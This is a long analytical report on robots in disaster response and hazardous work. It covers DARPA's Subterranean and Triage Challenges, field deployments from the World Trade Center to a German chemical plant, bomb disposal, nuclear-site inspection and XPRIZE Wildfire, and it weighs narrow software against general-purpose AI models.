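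CERBERUS lost the use of one ANYmal for a different reason. A moving obstacle blocked its path in the tunnel section, and after a while its software triggered a command to retrace its steps. The obstacle also blocked that route, and only the supervisor could cancel the command. The robot was out of contact, so it stayed there, still functional, until the end of the run. Another ANYmal got stuck in much the same way in the urban section, but it was within radio range, and the supervisor sent it to explore elsewhere.

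Both robots had the same gap in their software, but only the one that could fall back on an operator was able to continue. A narrow rule that cancelled the retreat after a few failed attempts might have been enough, but the team had not written one despite testing its robots on 86 days at 15 sites. Engineers can easily fix each such gap once they know about it, but an unfamiliar site will probably reveal another.

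The results are mixed by the standards of hazardous work. The robots returned useful maps within the hour, and nobody had to go in during the run. But at a real site, CSIRO would have had to abandon three ground robots or send people to fetch them.

### Mission-level autonomy for one fixed goal

The robots in Louisville had mission-level autonomy for minutes at a time, meaning that they chose which passage to explore, when to give up on it and when to return. In Brisbane they had it for half an hour. They had no general-purpose model, and the Louisville course was new to them.

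The robots could do without a general-purpose AI agent because people had fixed the goal in advance and defined it in terms software could calculate. Seeing as much new space as possible and reporting ten kinds of object did not require an understanding of why anyone wanted them found. The robots could not have switched to tracing a gas leak to its source or following a survivor's footprints unless someone had written software for that.

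This kind of narrowness is much less limiting than building a machine for one hatch, as at Fukushima. The Subterranean teams needed about three years to develop their systems, but did so before they knew the site, and on the day each team had 30 minutes to set up. A narrow system can therefore respond quickly to an unforeseen disaster if its task is foreseeable.

No team tried a general-purpose model, so the contest cannot show whether one would have done better. Tranzatto and colleagues listed understanding the surroundings, such as recognising stairs and doors, among the abilities their robots lacked. The supervisors partly made up for this, which suggests that a model able to interpret a scene could have taken over some of their work without having to choose the mission's goal.

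### Is searching simply easier than manipulating?

The contest arguably avoided much of the hard part of disaster work, because its robots only had to look. A robot that takes a wrong turn can usually go back, whereas one that drops a drill or breaks a valve may not get another chance. A planner can also use unmapped space to measure progress almost anywhere. There is no comparable measure to guide a robot in closing an unfamiliar valve, and at the Robotics Challenge small changes to known tasks were enough to cause failures.

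Searching was still difficult. The two best teams found 23 of 40 objects after years of work, and CSIRO's robots kept falling over. Searching and manipulation are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Tranzatto and colleagues note that their robots had little or no ability to move things out of their way. A robot that could push aside an obstacle or open a door might have reached more objects.

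The contest is therefore good evidence that narrow software can explore and map an unknown site, but weak evidence about jobs that involve handling what the robot finds there. Even for rescue, finding a mannequin tests only the first step, because somebody must then judge how badly a real person is hurt.

### From the contest into service

In 2021, Spot and ANYmal were already commercial robots, and CSIRO's partner Emesent sold the navigation software that its drones used. CERBERUS released its exploration planner as open source. In 2022, Tranzatto and colleagues expected their methods to be used for mapping construction sites and inspecting ships and industrial tanks.

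At Fukushima, robots have gone into service faster than autonomy has. In 2026 a person still directs Spot there, and METI's driverless trip across one scanned floor is only a research project. In some ways that trip is less ambitious than the mission robots attempted in Louisville. One nuclear plant is a poor guide to mines or factories, where a stuck robot is easier to retrieve. But a plant operator would understandably want more reliability than the robots showed in the contest.

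## The DARPA Triage Challenge, 2023 to 2026: finding and assessing casualties

For each mannequin in the Subterranean Challenge, a robot only had to report its location. DARPA's next contest, which began in November 2023, dealt with triage, the work of judging how badly each person is hurt and whom to treat first. Triage breaks down when casualties far outnumber medics. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025) gives the example of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which produced around 250 casualties within minutes and overwhelmed the city's trauma services.

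Each team sent drones and ground robots into a staged disaster in which actors and manikins had simulated wounds. The drones looked for people from above, and the ground robots went closer. Software then estimated each person's injuries, alertness, pulse and breathing from a distance, and the team's base station sent in a report, which in real use would go to medics.

### How the rules tightened

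The first event took place in Perry, Georgia, in autumn 2024. Eleven teams worked through a simulated plane crash, a convoy ambush and a battlefield, according to DARPA (2024). They had 20 to 30 minutes per course, had to stay at least a metre from the casualties, and did not have to report where anyone was, as DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* explains. Each casualty was worth up to 12 points. Eight of these were for identifying severe bleeding and breathing trouble, and teams earned only half of them for answers given in the second half of the run, but they lost no points for wrong answers.

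In 2025 teams also had to report locations, work at night, deal with casualties who walked around, and build a display for first responders. They now lost points for wrong answers. DARPA required "full autonomy", but this evidently did not cover all of the driving. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used by PRONTO, a University of Pennsylvania team. A person triggered its pulse and breathing measurements once the robot was in position, and the team listed autonomous driving to casualties as future work.

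DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), written for the final, required software to find, assess and categorise the casualties without human help. A team member could not mark a region of an image, take a photo, or even confirm a category that the software had proposed. People could still drive the robots part of the time, and on three of the four test courses a team without a robot could carry its sensors by hand. This roughly reversed the division of work in the Subterranean Challenge, where the robots mostly found their own way and a supervisor checked their detections.

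### The 2025 scores, by day and by night

DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives the scoring rule for 2025. A correct location earned 5 points. For severe bleeding and respiratory distress, each correct answer earned 4 points and each wrong one lost 2. Answers to three questions about alertness (eyes, speech and movement) gained or lost 2 points each, and answers to four questions about wounds gained or lost 1 each. Correct pulse and breathing rates earned 1 point each, with no penalty for errors. A complete and correct report was worth 25 points, with up to 8 more for speed. Teams could also earn points by noticing that a casualty's condition had changed.

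| Team | Night ambush | Aircraft attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 110 | 33 | 143 |

Robotika scored 36 and TTT scored nothing. The research company Battelle (2025) reports that DART, its drone-based system, had also won the first event. Only self-funded teams could win money in 2025, so the $300,000 first prize went to Coordinated Robotics (DARPA, 2025). That team had scored two points in the Subterranean final.

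The two runs produced very different rankings. DART scored 344 points fewer in the night ambush than in the aircraft attack and would have come fourth on the night run alone. UAS-DTU scored more than twice as much at night. The courses differed in more than lighting, and each team ran each course only once, so some of this may be luck. Still, a team's result in one staged disaster was a poor guide to its result in the next, which is worrying for equipment meant to work at any disaster.

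The University of Maryland says its team, RoboScout, received the award for finding the most casualties, but DART beat it by 98 points. DART must have made up the difference with faster or more accurate reports.

### The 2026 final

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes two lanes. In the first, courses called gates separately tested four skills: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing their injuries in detail, and measuring their vital signs. In the second, the robots worked with human medics.

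The score for the first gate shows how DARPA traded speed against false alarms:

score = 100 × Σ(L − 0.5K) / (C × T)

C is the number of casualties and T is the number of five-second intervals in the 15-minute run. The sum runs over all the intervals, where L is the number of casualties found by each interval and K is the number of false reports. A negative total counts as zero. If there are ten casualties, finding one after five minutes adds about 6.7 points, and a false report at the same moment subtracts about 3.3. A team therefore gains on average by reporting anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being a casualty, although DARPA also capped the number of reports.

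The four best teams in the gates could go on to the second lane if they had a working display for medics and had operated autonomously for at least 60 per cent of each run through the first three gates. Drones went in first, and medics followed ten minutes later. From then on, the condition of the simulated casualties changed. Each casualty with life-threatening injuries had a set time after which treatment came too late. Half the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted people, 30 per cent on the choice of whom to evacuate, and 20 per cent on the share of dying casualties whom the medics reached in time. A team got 15 extra points if its machines operated autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the run.

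According to Violante (2026) in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize using three Spot robots and drones it had built itself. In the scenario, a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered about asking for help. Under DARPA's rules, two teams each made a single run in the last round, so the result is weaker evidence of how they compare than the earlier rounds would be.

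### Chiron: separate detectors and a network of medical rules

Two teams have explained in detail how their software assessed injuries. Chiron, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a separate narrow AI model for each sign, such as bleeding, breathing trouble or closed eyes. Different groups built these models, which often produced no result because a sensor had failed or something blocked the view.

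The team therefore combined them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and signs in which each item has a probability that depends on the items that directly influence it, its "parents". The probability of any complete set of findings is the product of these:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Chiron had no suitable data from which to learn the probabilities, so it interviewed three emergency-medicine experts and turned their judgements into numbers. When the experts said that one thing almost always causes another, as a severed leg causes severe bleeding, the team used a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. It set the probability that a person with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. The network can also infer causes from signs. Suppose that 20 per cent of casualties have head wounds, and that 30 per cent of the others have closed eyes. Seeing closed eyes then raises the probability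 of a head wound from 20 to about 37 per cent.

At the 2024 event, Chiron had to answer 180 questions about 20 casualties over two runs. The detectors alone answered 55 questions, 25 of them correctly. With the network, the system answered 171, 96 of them correctly, which raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 14 to 53 per cent. Chiron came fourth of the eleven teams, although a hardware failure spoiled its third run.

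Much of that gain came from informed guessing. The detectors gave nothing on head wounds, torso wounds or movement, but the network inferred 34 correct answers from other signs and the experts' probabilities. These made up nearly half of the improvement. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) shows that the system did better than picking answers at random. A harder test would compare it with a system that always gives the most common answer, since many casualties have no wound in any given place. The 2024 scoring also did not penalise wrong guesses. When the system did answer, its accuracy rose only from 46 to 56 per cent.

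### PRONTO: general-purpose models that answer yes or no

PRONTO used vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take in images and text and reply in text. Unlike vision-language-action models, they do not control the robot's movements. In 2024 the team further trained one of them, LLaVA, on pictures of about 50 simulated casualties. The model was too large for the robots' computers, so the robots sent their images to a shared computer at the base station, which took up to 30 seconds to process the images of each casualty.

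For 2025 the team chose a much smaller model, NVILA-Lite-2B, trained it on about 500 casualties and ran it on the robots. Long prompts had made the earlier model less accurate, so the team now showed the model two views of each person and asked a series of short questions, such as whether the torso was injured. The team tested this model against two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on top of DINOv3, a general image-processing network. The other used Grounding DINO to find objects that match a word such as "wound", then worked out which part of the body the object was on.

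| Question | Vision-language model | DINOv3 classifier | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| Eyes | 80.6% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| Head wound | 79.1% | 69.1% | 83.5% |
| Torso wound | 74.6% | 52.1% | 62.6% |
| Leg wound | 64.2% | 35.6% | 48.2% |
| Arm wound | 68.7% | 55.3% | 54.0% |

These are the shares of correct answers on PRONTO's own validation images. The vision-language model was best on four of the six questions, by between 12 and 24 percentage points, and the team used whichever method was best for each question. This is fairly good evidence that a general-purpose model can improve a robot's perception. However, both alternatives were also built on networks trained on broad data, so the results don't cleanly compare general with narrow software.

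The vision-language model also handled tasks that would have been awkward for a set of detectors. It assessed from a transcript whether a casualty was speaking coherently, and a version without the extra training described people and their surroundings so that responders could find them. It also had to tell manikins from actors because manikins have no pulse, a task that real rescues don't require.

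The robot was still not a general-purpose agent. The model answered questions that people had written beforehand and filled in a form with fields DARPA had chosen. It could not decide to check a second casualty first or go and look for a missing child. A ban on general-purpose models would remove the best method for four of the six questions, while a ban on agents would not.

RoboScout seems to have combined several kinds of software too. Maryland Today's *robots to the rescue* describes drones that put each person they find on a map, robot dogs that approach and use a language model to talk to the injured, and an inference engine that weighs the observations. The article predates the final, so the winning version may have been different.

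The contest probably understates what general-purpose models could do by late 2026. DARPA did not allow internet or cloud access during the runs, because disasters often cut it off. Teams could use only models that ran on computers they brought, and PRONTO's model was tiny compared with the best ones. A larger model might assess wounds much better, if rescuers could power it on site or had an internet connection.

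### Pulse, breathing and blood that the cameras cannot see

The worst result in PRONTO's table is for severe bleeding, and it is also the most important because severe bleeding can kill within minutes. All three methods did about as well as a coin toss. This is partly a software problem. DARPA's definition relies on visible signs, such as pooling blood or blood on at least four parts of the body, so better models and more training images should help.

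The robots could not check for blood underneath a casualty. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a speaker says that a medic will often roll a casualty over and feel along the back for blood, but "our robots don't do that". DARPA's rules barred the machines from touching casualties or moving rubble. In 2026, ground robots also had to stay at least two metres away, and the largest drones ten metres. Even without these rules, a drone or small wheeled robot could not turn an adult over. A better model could only infer hidden bleeding from other signs, as Chiron's network did.

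The limit is therefore mostly in the robots' hardware, though a robot with strong arms would also need software that could turn an injured person without worsening a spinal injury. DARPA is looking for such machines separately. Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, reports that the agency wants "medicbots" that can join together to drag a wounded person to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs.

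Vital signs were hard to measure for much the same reason. A medic can feel a pulse by hand, but PRONTO's robots had to measure it from a distance. One method, based on slight changes in skin colour, took about 45 seconds and often failed when the camera had no clear view of skin. Radar worked if the person kept still, so the robot used a loudspeaker to ask them to. For breathing, a thermal camera aimed at the nostrils agreed with a chest sensor about 90 per cent of the time, but only when the air was clearly cooler or warmer than the person's breath and skin.

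A neural network that PRONTO used to measure pulse in 2024 failed less noticeably. Its readings looked reasonable, but the team later found that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was. DARPA took the true rate from sports monitors worn by healthy actors, so a reading in that range could easily be right. Someone losing a lot of blood usually has a much faster pulse, which the network would have reported as normal.

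### What the medic decides, and what an error costs

In the final, the machines estimated where the casualties were and how urgent each one was, and proposed an order of evacuation. The medics decided whom to go to and gave the treatment. Each medic could see the results on a phone strapped to the chest. At a minimum, the display showed where each casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and whether there was severe bleeding or respiratory distress. PRONTO's display also coloured each casualty by severity and opened a full report with a photograph. Teams had at least an hour to show the medics how to use their display, and could let the medics send corrections to the system.

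DARPA describes this as keeping humans in the loop, which is true in the sense that no machine treats anyone. But a medic with dozens of casualties cannot check every assessment, so the order on the screen can determine who gets help first. A medic who reaches someone wrongly marked as urgent will see the mistake after losing a few minutes. If the software wrongly marks a bleeding person as non-urgent, nobody may discover the error until it is too late. By DARPA's definitions, a casualty with severe bleeding needs treatment within 5 minutes and one with a blocked airway within 10, while a non-urgent casualty should survive at least 25 without help.

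The scoring only partly reflected this difference. In 2025, teams lost 2 points for missing a haemorrhage or reporting one that was not there, and gained 4 for a correct answer. Someone tossing a coin would have gained a point per casualty on average. These rules were a sensible way to get research teams to attempt a hard question, but a poor guide to when a medic should trust the answer. The medic lane came closer to reflecting the real consequences, because a dying casualty whom no medic reached in time lowered the score. But its rules did not compare the result with what the same medics could do without robots, the comparison a rescue service would most want.

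The most dangerous error may be marking a living person as dead. DARPA's "deceased" category requires a casualty to be unresponsive and have no detectable vital signs. A robot whose radar and cameras often miss a pulse could easily apply that label to someone who is unconscious and half hidden under a table. The dead share the lowest evacuation priority with people who can walk. A medic can check for signs of life by touch in seconds, so it would make sense to treat a robot's "deceased" label as a request for that check whenever one is possible.

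The robots could also hurt people directly. DARPA ended a run immediately if a robot hit a casualty, and required every team to be able to stop its robots remotely. The need for these precautions depends on a robot's weight and how close it gets to people, not on its software.

Maryland's researchers expect later systems to do more. They say future robots could weigh injuries against the available medical resources, move people to safety and attach sensors to them. Moving people would mainly require a stronger robot, but a robot that weighed one casualty's needs against another's would be making a decision that the contest left to the medic.

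## Robots in service: collapsed buildings, fires, bomb disposal and inspection

Contest organisers choose the tasks in advance and can stop a run when something goes wrong. The fullest record of robots working without those protections comes from Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who has taken robots to disasters since 2001. Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014) reports that Murphy's book covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, including 15 in which Murphy took part. *Summary of 47 Known Disaster Robot Deployments 2001-2015*, from Murphy's research centre, CRASAR, brings the count to the end of 2015. Its total works out to about three known deployments a year worldwide, while hundreds of disasters happen each year.

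Ground robots dominated disaster response until about 2005, and small drones then became the standard tool. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) reports that responders had used a drone at every disaster in the record since 2011 except a South Korean ferry accident, where they used an underwater robot.

### Murphy's record of failures

*Analysis Of Human Errors in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, by Murphy, Manzini and Peres, sets out and extends Murphy's scheme for sorting failures by cause and effect. Physical failures occur in the machine, such as a broken track. Human failures are either mistakes, in which someone chooses the wrong action, such as flying a mission with the wrong technique, or slips, in which someone attempts the right action but does it incorrectly, such as by doing a step out of order. A failure is terminal if the robot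 does not complete its mission, and non-terminal if the mission is only late or its results are worse than they should have been.

In the interview *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy counts 13 terminal failures in the 34 disasters and attributes about 51 per cent of failures to human error. The percentage probably covers lesser failures too, since seven out of 13 would be 54 per cent. Murphy also blames designers for some of the errors.

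This is close to what Atkeson and colleagues concluded from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where operators' errors badly hurt the best teams' results. Some human errors would disappear if software did more of the driving, but others come from the work around the robot, and software on the robot would not prevent those.

### The World Trade Center, 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Murphy's team took small robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center. People drove them by remote control. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* reports that the robots reached places that people and dogs could not, and went two to three times farther into the rubble than cameras on poles, the most similar tool.

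The site also had military robots designed to search buildings for enemy fighters, but they were too big. Murphy says in Uncrewed Systems' *Professor Robin Murphy* that only shoebox-sized or snake-like robots went into the rubble pile. Bomb squad robots had also been too large and heavy for the rubble of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

Even a small robot has trouble once it is inside. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, Murphy says a robot can go from a concrete floor to shag carpet and then to concrete ground into sand by the collapse. Water from sprinklers and sewers turns the sand and dust into something like mud, and every turn makes the route harder. Murphy adds that every disaster has brought some surprise involving perception. The Subterranean Challenge had stairs, rails and narrow passages, but little resembling these conditions.

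The robots found human remains at the World Trade Center but no survivors. Rescuers pulled the last living person out about 27 hours after the second tower fell, so the robots had very little time to find anyone alive. Well-documented cases from any disaster of a ground robot locating a living person under rubble are hard to find, if they exist. Drones have done better outdoors. In May 2013, for example, police in Saskatchewan used one with a thermal camera to find an injured driver who had wandered away from a crash.

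Trained people rarely find anyone deep in rubble, so the lack of survivors found by robots is weaker evidence against them than it seems. According to slides by Murphy (2010), a New York team of 82 people found six survivors in eight days after the Haiti earthquake. About 80 per cent of survivors are on the surface or lightly trapped. The rest take 12 to 18 hours to find, and ten people then need another 4 to 10 hours to free each one. Murphy estimates that people can be saved for roughly 48 hours. A robot that cut an 18-hour search to nine hours would save a large part of that time.

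After a robot found someone, people would still have to do most of the work. When rescuers lift a heavy weight off a limb, the limb can release substances that cause shock and kidney failure, so a medic has to give the right drugs at the right moment. By Murphy's figures, trapped people get medical attention only in about the last 20 minutes. A small robot that let a medic see and talk to them earlier might help, and it would need no more autonomy than the robots of 2001 had.

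### Drones after Hurricane Ian, 2022

Hurricane Ian struck Florida on 28 September 2022. Nine squads of experienced drone pilots from 14 agencies and institutions flew 34 missions in the first four days after the wind dropped. They flew the drones manually to inspect bridges and other infrastructure, and used automatic flight software to photograph whole areas for maps.

Murphy and colleagues went through the logs and found 51 human errors. Thirty missions delivered usable data, but in 27 of them the data was late or worse than it should have been. Only three missions had no errors. Most of the errors, 35 of the 51, were failures to follow a procedure and had little to do with flying. Squads handed in files from 27 missions with the wrong names or in the wrong format, usually all at once in the evening. Data managers had to work out by hand which flight each file came from, and the results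 reached the incident commanders late for their evening planning.

The logs also give a rough measure of how narrow automation affects errors. Pilots made 12 errors in setting up or controlling the drone on the 17 missions with manual flights, and 4 on the 20 missions with automatic ones (three missions had both). Procedural errors were more common on the automatic flights, with 22 compared to 13 on the manual ones. The comparison is imperfect because the automatic flights were for mapping, which involves more data. Still, it suggests that the flight software prevented errors in the air but not on the ground.

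The squads failed to complete four missions. In one, they forgot to switch on the recording and then did not check it. In the other three, a bug in the automatic flight software left them with no usable data. Murphy and colleagues count these three as human errors because the squads could have flown again with a different program. That makes sense for a study of procedures, but it means that a high share of failures attributed to human error can include a fair number caused by software.

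More training might not have helped much. Every squad had trained or deployed with the same data rules within the past year, the task force leader reviewed them again on arrival, and each mission came with a slip of paper showing the right format. The squads were tired, and the rules conflicted with the ones they followed at home. A short program that used the mission list to name the files could have prevented many of the delays. A general-purpose model could also check the data on a laptop, without controlling a drone.

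### A valve in a burnt chemical plant, 2024

In November 2024, a robot in Germany did almost exactly the job that no robot could do at Fukushima in 2011. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), who helped carry out the mission, describe it in *Lessons from the Field*. Two weeks after a fire at a chemical plant, staff discovered a highly explosive gas in a damaged reactor vessel, where a shock could set it off. The plant stopped production and kept everyone about 200 metres away. To make the gas safe, someone had to open a valve next to the vessel by at least 45 degrees to let in an inert gas, but turning the valve might itself cause an explosion.

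The team used a Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm, from a family of machines made for bomb disposal. The fire services' other robots were too big and heavy. The Telemax could barely reach the valve, which was 1.5 metres up and about a metre away, and it risked tipping over if it stretched. After a rehearsal on a similar valve in another building, the plant's locksmiths made an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could turn the lever without a precise grip, even if the arm was slightly out of position. Yellow tape made the tip visible in the dark, and the tool was fastened to the gripper because dropping it could have set off the gas.

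Operators then drove the robot by remote control, with a member of the plant's crisis team beside them to identify the vessel and the valve. The robot took about ten minutes to get into position and then opened the valve. A drone was supposed to film from a second angle, but its radio signal did not carry inside the building. The fire brigade used another drone to look at a flowmeter from outside and confirmed that the inert gas was flowing.

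The mission passes most of the tests for hazardous work. The robot did the job, the drone confirmed the result, and the robot returned, though with damaged seals and tracks. The mission does less well at keeping people out of the hazardous area, because the staircase was too narrow for the robot to drive up easily, and the team chose the Telemax partly because people could carry it.

The robot's software contributed almost nothing. The university team had built a box of laser scanners, thermal cameras and computers that could have mapped the building and driven the robot to a chosen point, which would have been useful because everyone knew where the vessel was. They had to leave the box behind because it was not sealed against water and acid, and it needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over 200 metres in the time available. For the same reasons, they could not have used a general-purpose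 agent on that box in place of its narrow software.

People did all of the general problem-solving, and the most inventive part was a piece of metalwork. An AI model might have suggested the rope loop, but it could have done that without controlling the robot.

### Bomb disposal: fifty years of teleoperation

The Telemax was well suited to the valve because bomb disposal also requires a compact robot with a precise arm and an operator at a safe distance. Bomb disposal is the longest-running success of teleoperation. In 1972 the British Army built the Wheelbarrow, a small tracked machine, to deal with car bombs in Northern Ireland. More than 400 Wheelbarrows are often said to have been lost on operations, many in explosions that might otherwise have killed a technician.

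On a typical call-out, the police first clear the area. The bomb technicians set up outside the cordon and ask witnesses what they saw. They then drive the robot to the object and look at it from several sides through the cameras. The robot can open a car door, cut a bag, or put an X-ray panel behind a parcel. If the technicians decide that the object is a bomb, they usually send the robot in with a disruptor, a gun that fires a jet of water meant to tear the circuit apart before it can set off the explosive. Afterwards they use the robot to search for a second device. A technician in a protective suit often still has to walk up at the end to confirm that everything is safe and collect evidence.

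The operators have good reasons to make the decisions themselves. The bomb's maker may have disguised it as a familiar device to trap whoever tries to disarm it, and a wrong shot can set off the charge or destroy evidence. Software would also have few examples of each new design to learn from. Waiting usually does little harm once the area is empty. The robot has to travel only a short distance, and a cable can replace the radio link where the team's own jammers, which block remote triggers, would interfere with it.

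Narrow automation can still help the operator. An arm that moves to a stored position or keeps its gripper level is easier to control, and the operator chooses what it touches. The robot's hardware can do far more than its usual job. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive charge that killed a gunman. People made that decision, and no restriction on the robot's software would have affected it.

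### Inspection on a recorded route

Inspection robots have more autonomy than bomb-disposal robots, largely because their work is repetitive. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites Boston Dynamics' figure of more than 1,500 Spot robots with customers and describes inspection as an early commercial use for models that interpret what a robot sees.

Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, explain how such a robot learns its round:

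1. An operator drives Spot through the building while a laser scanner, cameras and motion sensors build a three-dimensional map.
2. Software turns the recorded path into a network of points joined by lines. Operators correct it and mark the charging dock and the places where the robot should take readings.
3. The operators choose the readings for each place and set a timetable.
4. Spot walks the round by itself, comparing new laser scans with the map to work out where it is. If an obstacle blocks a line, the software removes that line for the time being and finds another way. When the battery runs low, it sends the robot to its dock.

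The whole preparation at a new site can take less than an hour. The team ran the system for several weeks at two places in Oxfordshire, a robotics test hall and the hall of the JET fusion reactor. Spot took pictures and recorded temperature and humidity at both, and at JET it also measured gamma radiation for a minute at a time.

| | Test hall, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 49 days | 35 days |
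| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Interventions, leaving out minor ones | 13 | 6 |
| Average time between them, as reported | 78 hours | 140 hours |

The reported averages count every hour of the day, and the robot spent most of those hours on its dock. Counting only working hours, a person had to step in about once an hour in the test hall and about once every three hours at JET. That is much less impressive than once every few days, though faults tended to cluster, and the robot went two weeks without one at each site. In most interventions, a person restarted software or told the robot where it was. In the test hall, Spot completed 673 of 730 planned readings, or 92 per cent.

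This record is good enough for inspection, because a missed reading can usually wait until the afternoon, but it would be poor for a robot looking for someone in a burning building. Robots can work on rough ground without constant help. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) describes three missions on Mount Etna in which a legged robot measured volcanic gas and needed 43, 0 and 22 seconds of intervention. On the mission with no intervention, it walked down into a crater and out again.

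Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, shows how long it takes to bring even a proven robot into regular use. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* dates the site's first trial of the robot dog Spot, which lasted three days, to 2021. Staff spent the next two years choosing jobs for Spot and running demonstrations before they sent it into a highly radioactive area in 2023/24. In 2025 they operated it from outside the site for the first time, over a secure link. The company now plans to move Spot into routine operations, about five years after the first trial.

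At Sellafield, Spot makes 3D scans, takes photographs and measures radiation. It has also sorted waste and filmed inside Calder Hall, where asbestos keeps people out, according to Caithness Business' *Sellafield Robots Leading An Evolution In Nuclear Decommissioning*. It could also wipe surfaces to test for contamination. Staff at the site do hundreds of these tests. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes the first trial of a tool that lets a four-legged robot do them. The tool is new hardware for one narrow task, fitted to a robot that can already reach the places that need testing.

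Some inspection robots now use general-purpose models to interpret readings. An ordinary inspection robot records pictures for people to look at later. Boston Dynamics has built Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model, into its inspection software to read gauges and interpret site conditions. A misreading by the model can be dangerous. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) gives the example of a robot that misses a dangerous reading on a high-pressure system, so that a small fault grows into a serious one. The paper presents a separate detector for known kinds of misreading and for unfamiliar conditions, which ran live on a Spot robot.

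A robot that reads gauges in this way is not a general-purpose agent, since people still choose the route and the readings. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes, as a next step, that the robot decide by itself to look again from another angle or check a related valve, which would make it more like a general-purpose agent. Looking again is fairly harmless, but turning the valve would be riskier.

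### Fighting fires, from water cannon to XPRIZE Wildfire

Fire services have mostly used robots as remote-controlled water cannons. During the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019, the Paris fire brigade sent Colossus, a tracked machine with a hose, into the nave when falling debris made it too dangerous for firefighters. An operator steered the machine and aimed the water. Colossus had to withstand heat and pull a heavy hose, but it relied very little on software.

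XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition run by the non-profit XPRIZE, tested the opposite approach. It asked teams to find and completely put out a fire within ten minutes of ignition, anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres, with no human intervention. The systems also had to ignore decoys such as barbecues and campfires. The finals took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. Each team had to watch the area for eight hours, during which the organisers could light up to three fires (XPRIZE, *Finals Testing Recap*, 2026).

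Twenty-nine teams qualified for the contest and five reached the finals, but only three took the test. The table shows their methods and awards.

| Team | How it found and confirmed a fire | What its drones dropped | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared sensors on a tower, aircraft with thermal cameras | Balls of fire retardant | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad Networks | 170 solar-powered gas sensors on the ground, then an infrared drone | Water | $0.8 million |
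| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms, then a drone with a thermal camera | A suppressant in balloons | $0.5 million |

Nobody won the $3.5 million grand prize. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three teams detected fires and two of them attacked one, but none put a fire out completely in time. Detection was less reliable than this short account suggests. Mouallem, who was at the finals, writes in *How to win an XPRIZE* that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two fires and had less than two hours left when it chose to try a third. Anduril still won the detection bonus.

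All three systems had a narrow task. XPRIZE had fixed the goal, and the software only had to recognise a fire, locate it and direct drones to it. AURA's software estimated a fire's position by projecting a line from the camera onto a terrain model, and improved the estimate by combining views from several cameras. A more general model might recognise smoke better or be less likely to mistake a barbecue for a wildfire, and Anduril's two misses suggest there was room for improvement.

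Putting the fire out depends much more on hardware. If the area were a square with all the drones at its centre, the corners would be about 22 kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only 17 kilometres in ten minutes, and detecting the fire takes up part of that time. A team would need several bases or much faster aircraft. XPRIZE notes in its description of Dryad's system that a drone can put out a fire in its first stage but not an established one. Even if an agent planned the response perfectly, the drones would still have to deliver enough water before the fire grew too large for them to put out.

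### What holds wider use back

Murphy's 2010 slides listed robots that were on site but nobody used, and the German mission is a recent example of equipment that was left behind. The obstacles vary considerably by type of work.

The evidence on cost is fairly thin. In *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy recommends that agencies lease robots so that they don't have to recover the costs of training and maintenance immediately. Agencies cannot know in advance how much training a new technology will require. Drones are cheap and have spread faster than ground robots, which fits the idea that cost matters. But drones can fly over the rubble that stops ground robots, so price may not be the main reason they have spread faster.

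Maintenance takes more work after a real emergency than after a demonstration. After a single short mission, the German team had to decontaminate the Telemax and replace parts that the corrosive air had damaged. At JET and the test hall, most maintenance was restarting software, which is easy if someone who knows how is nearby.

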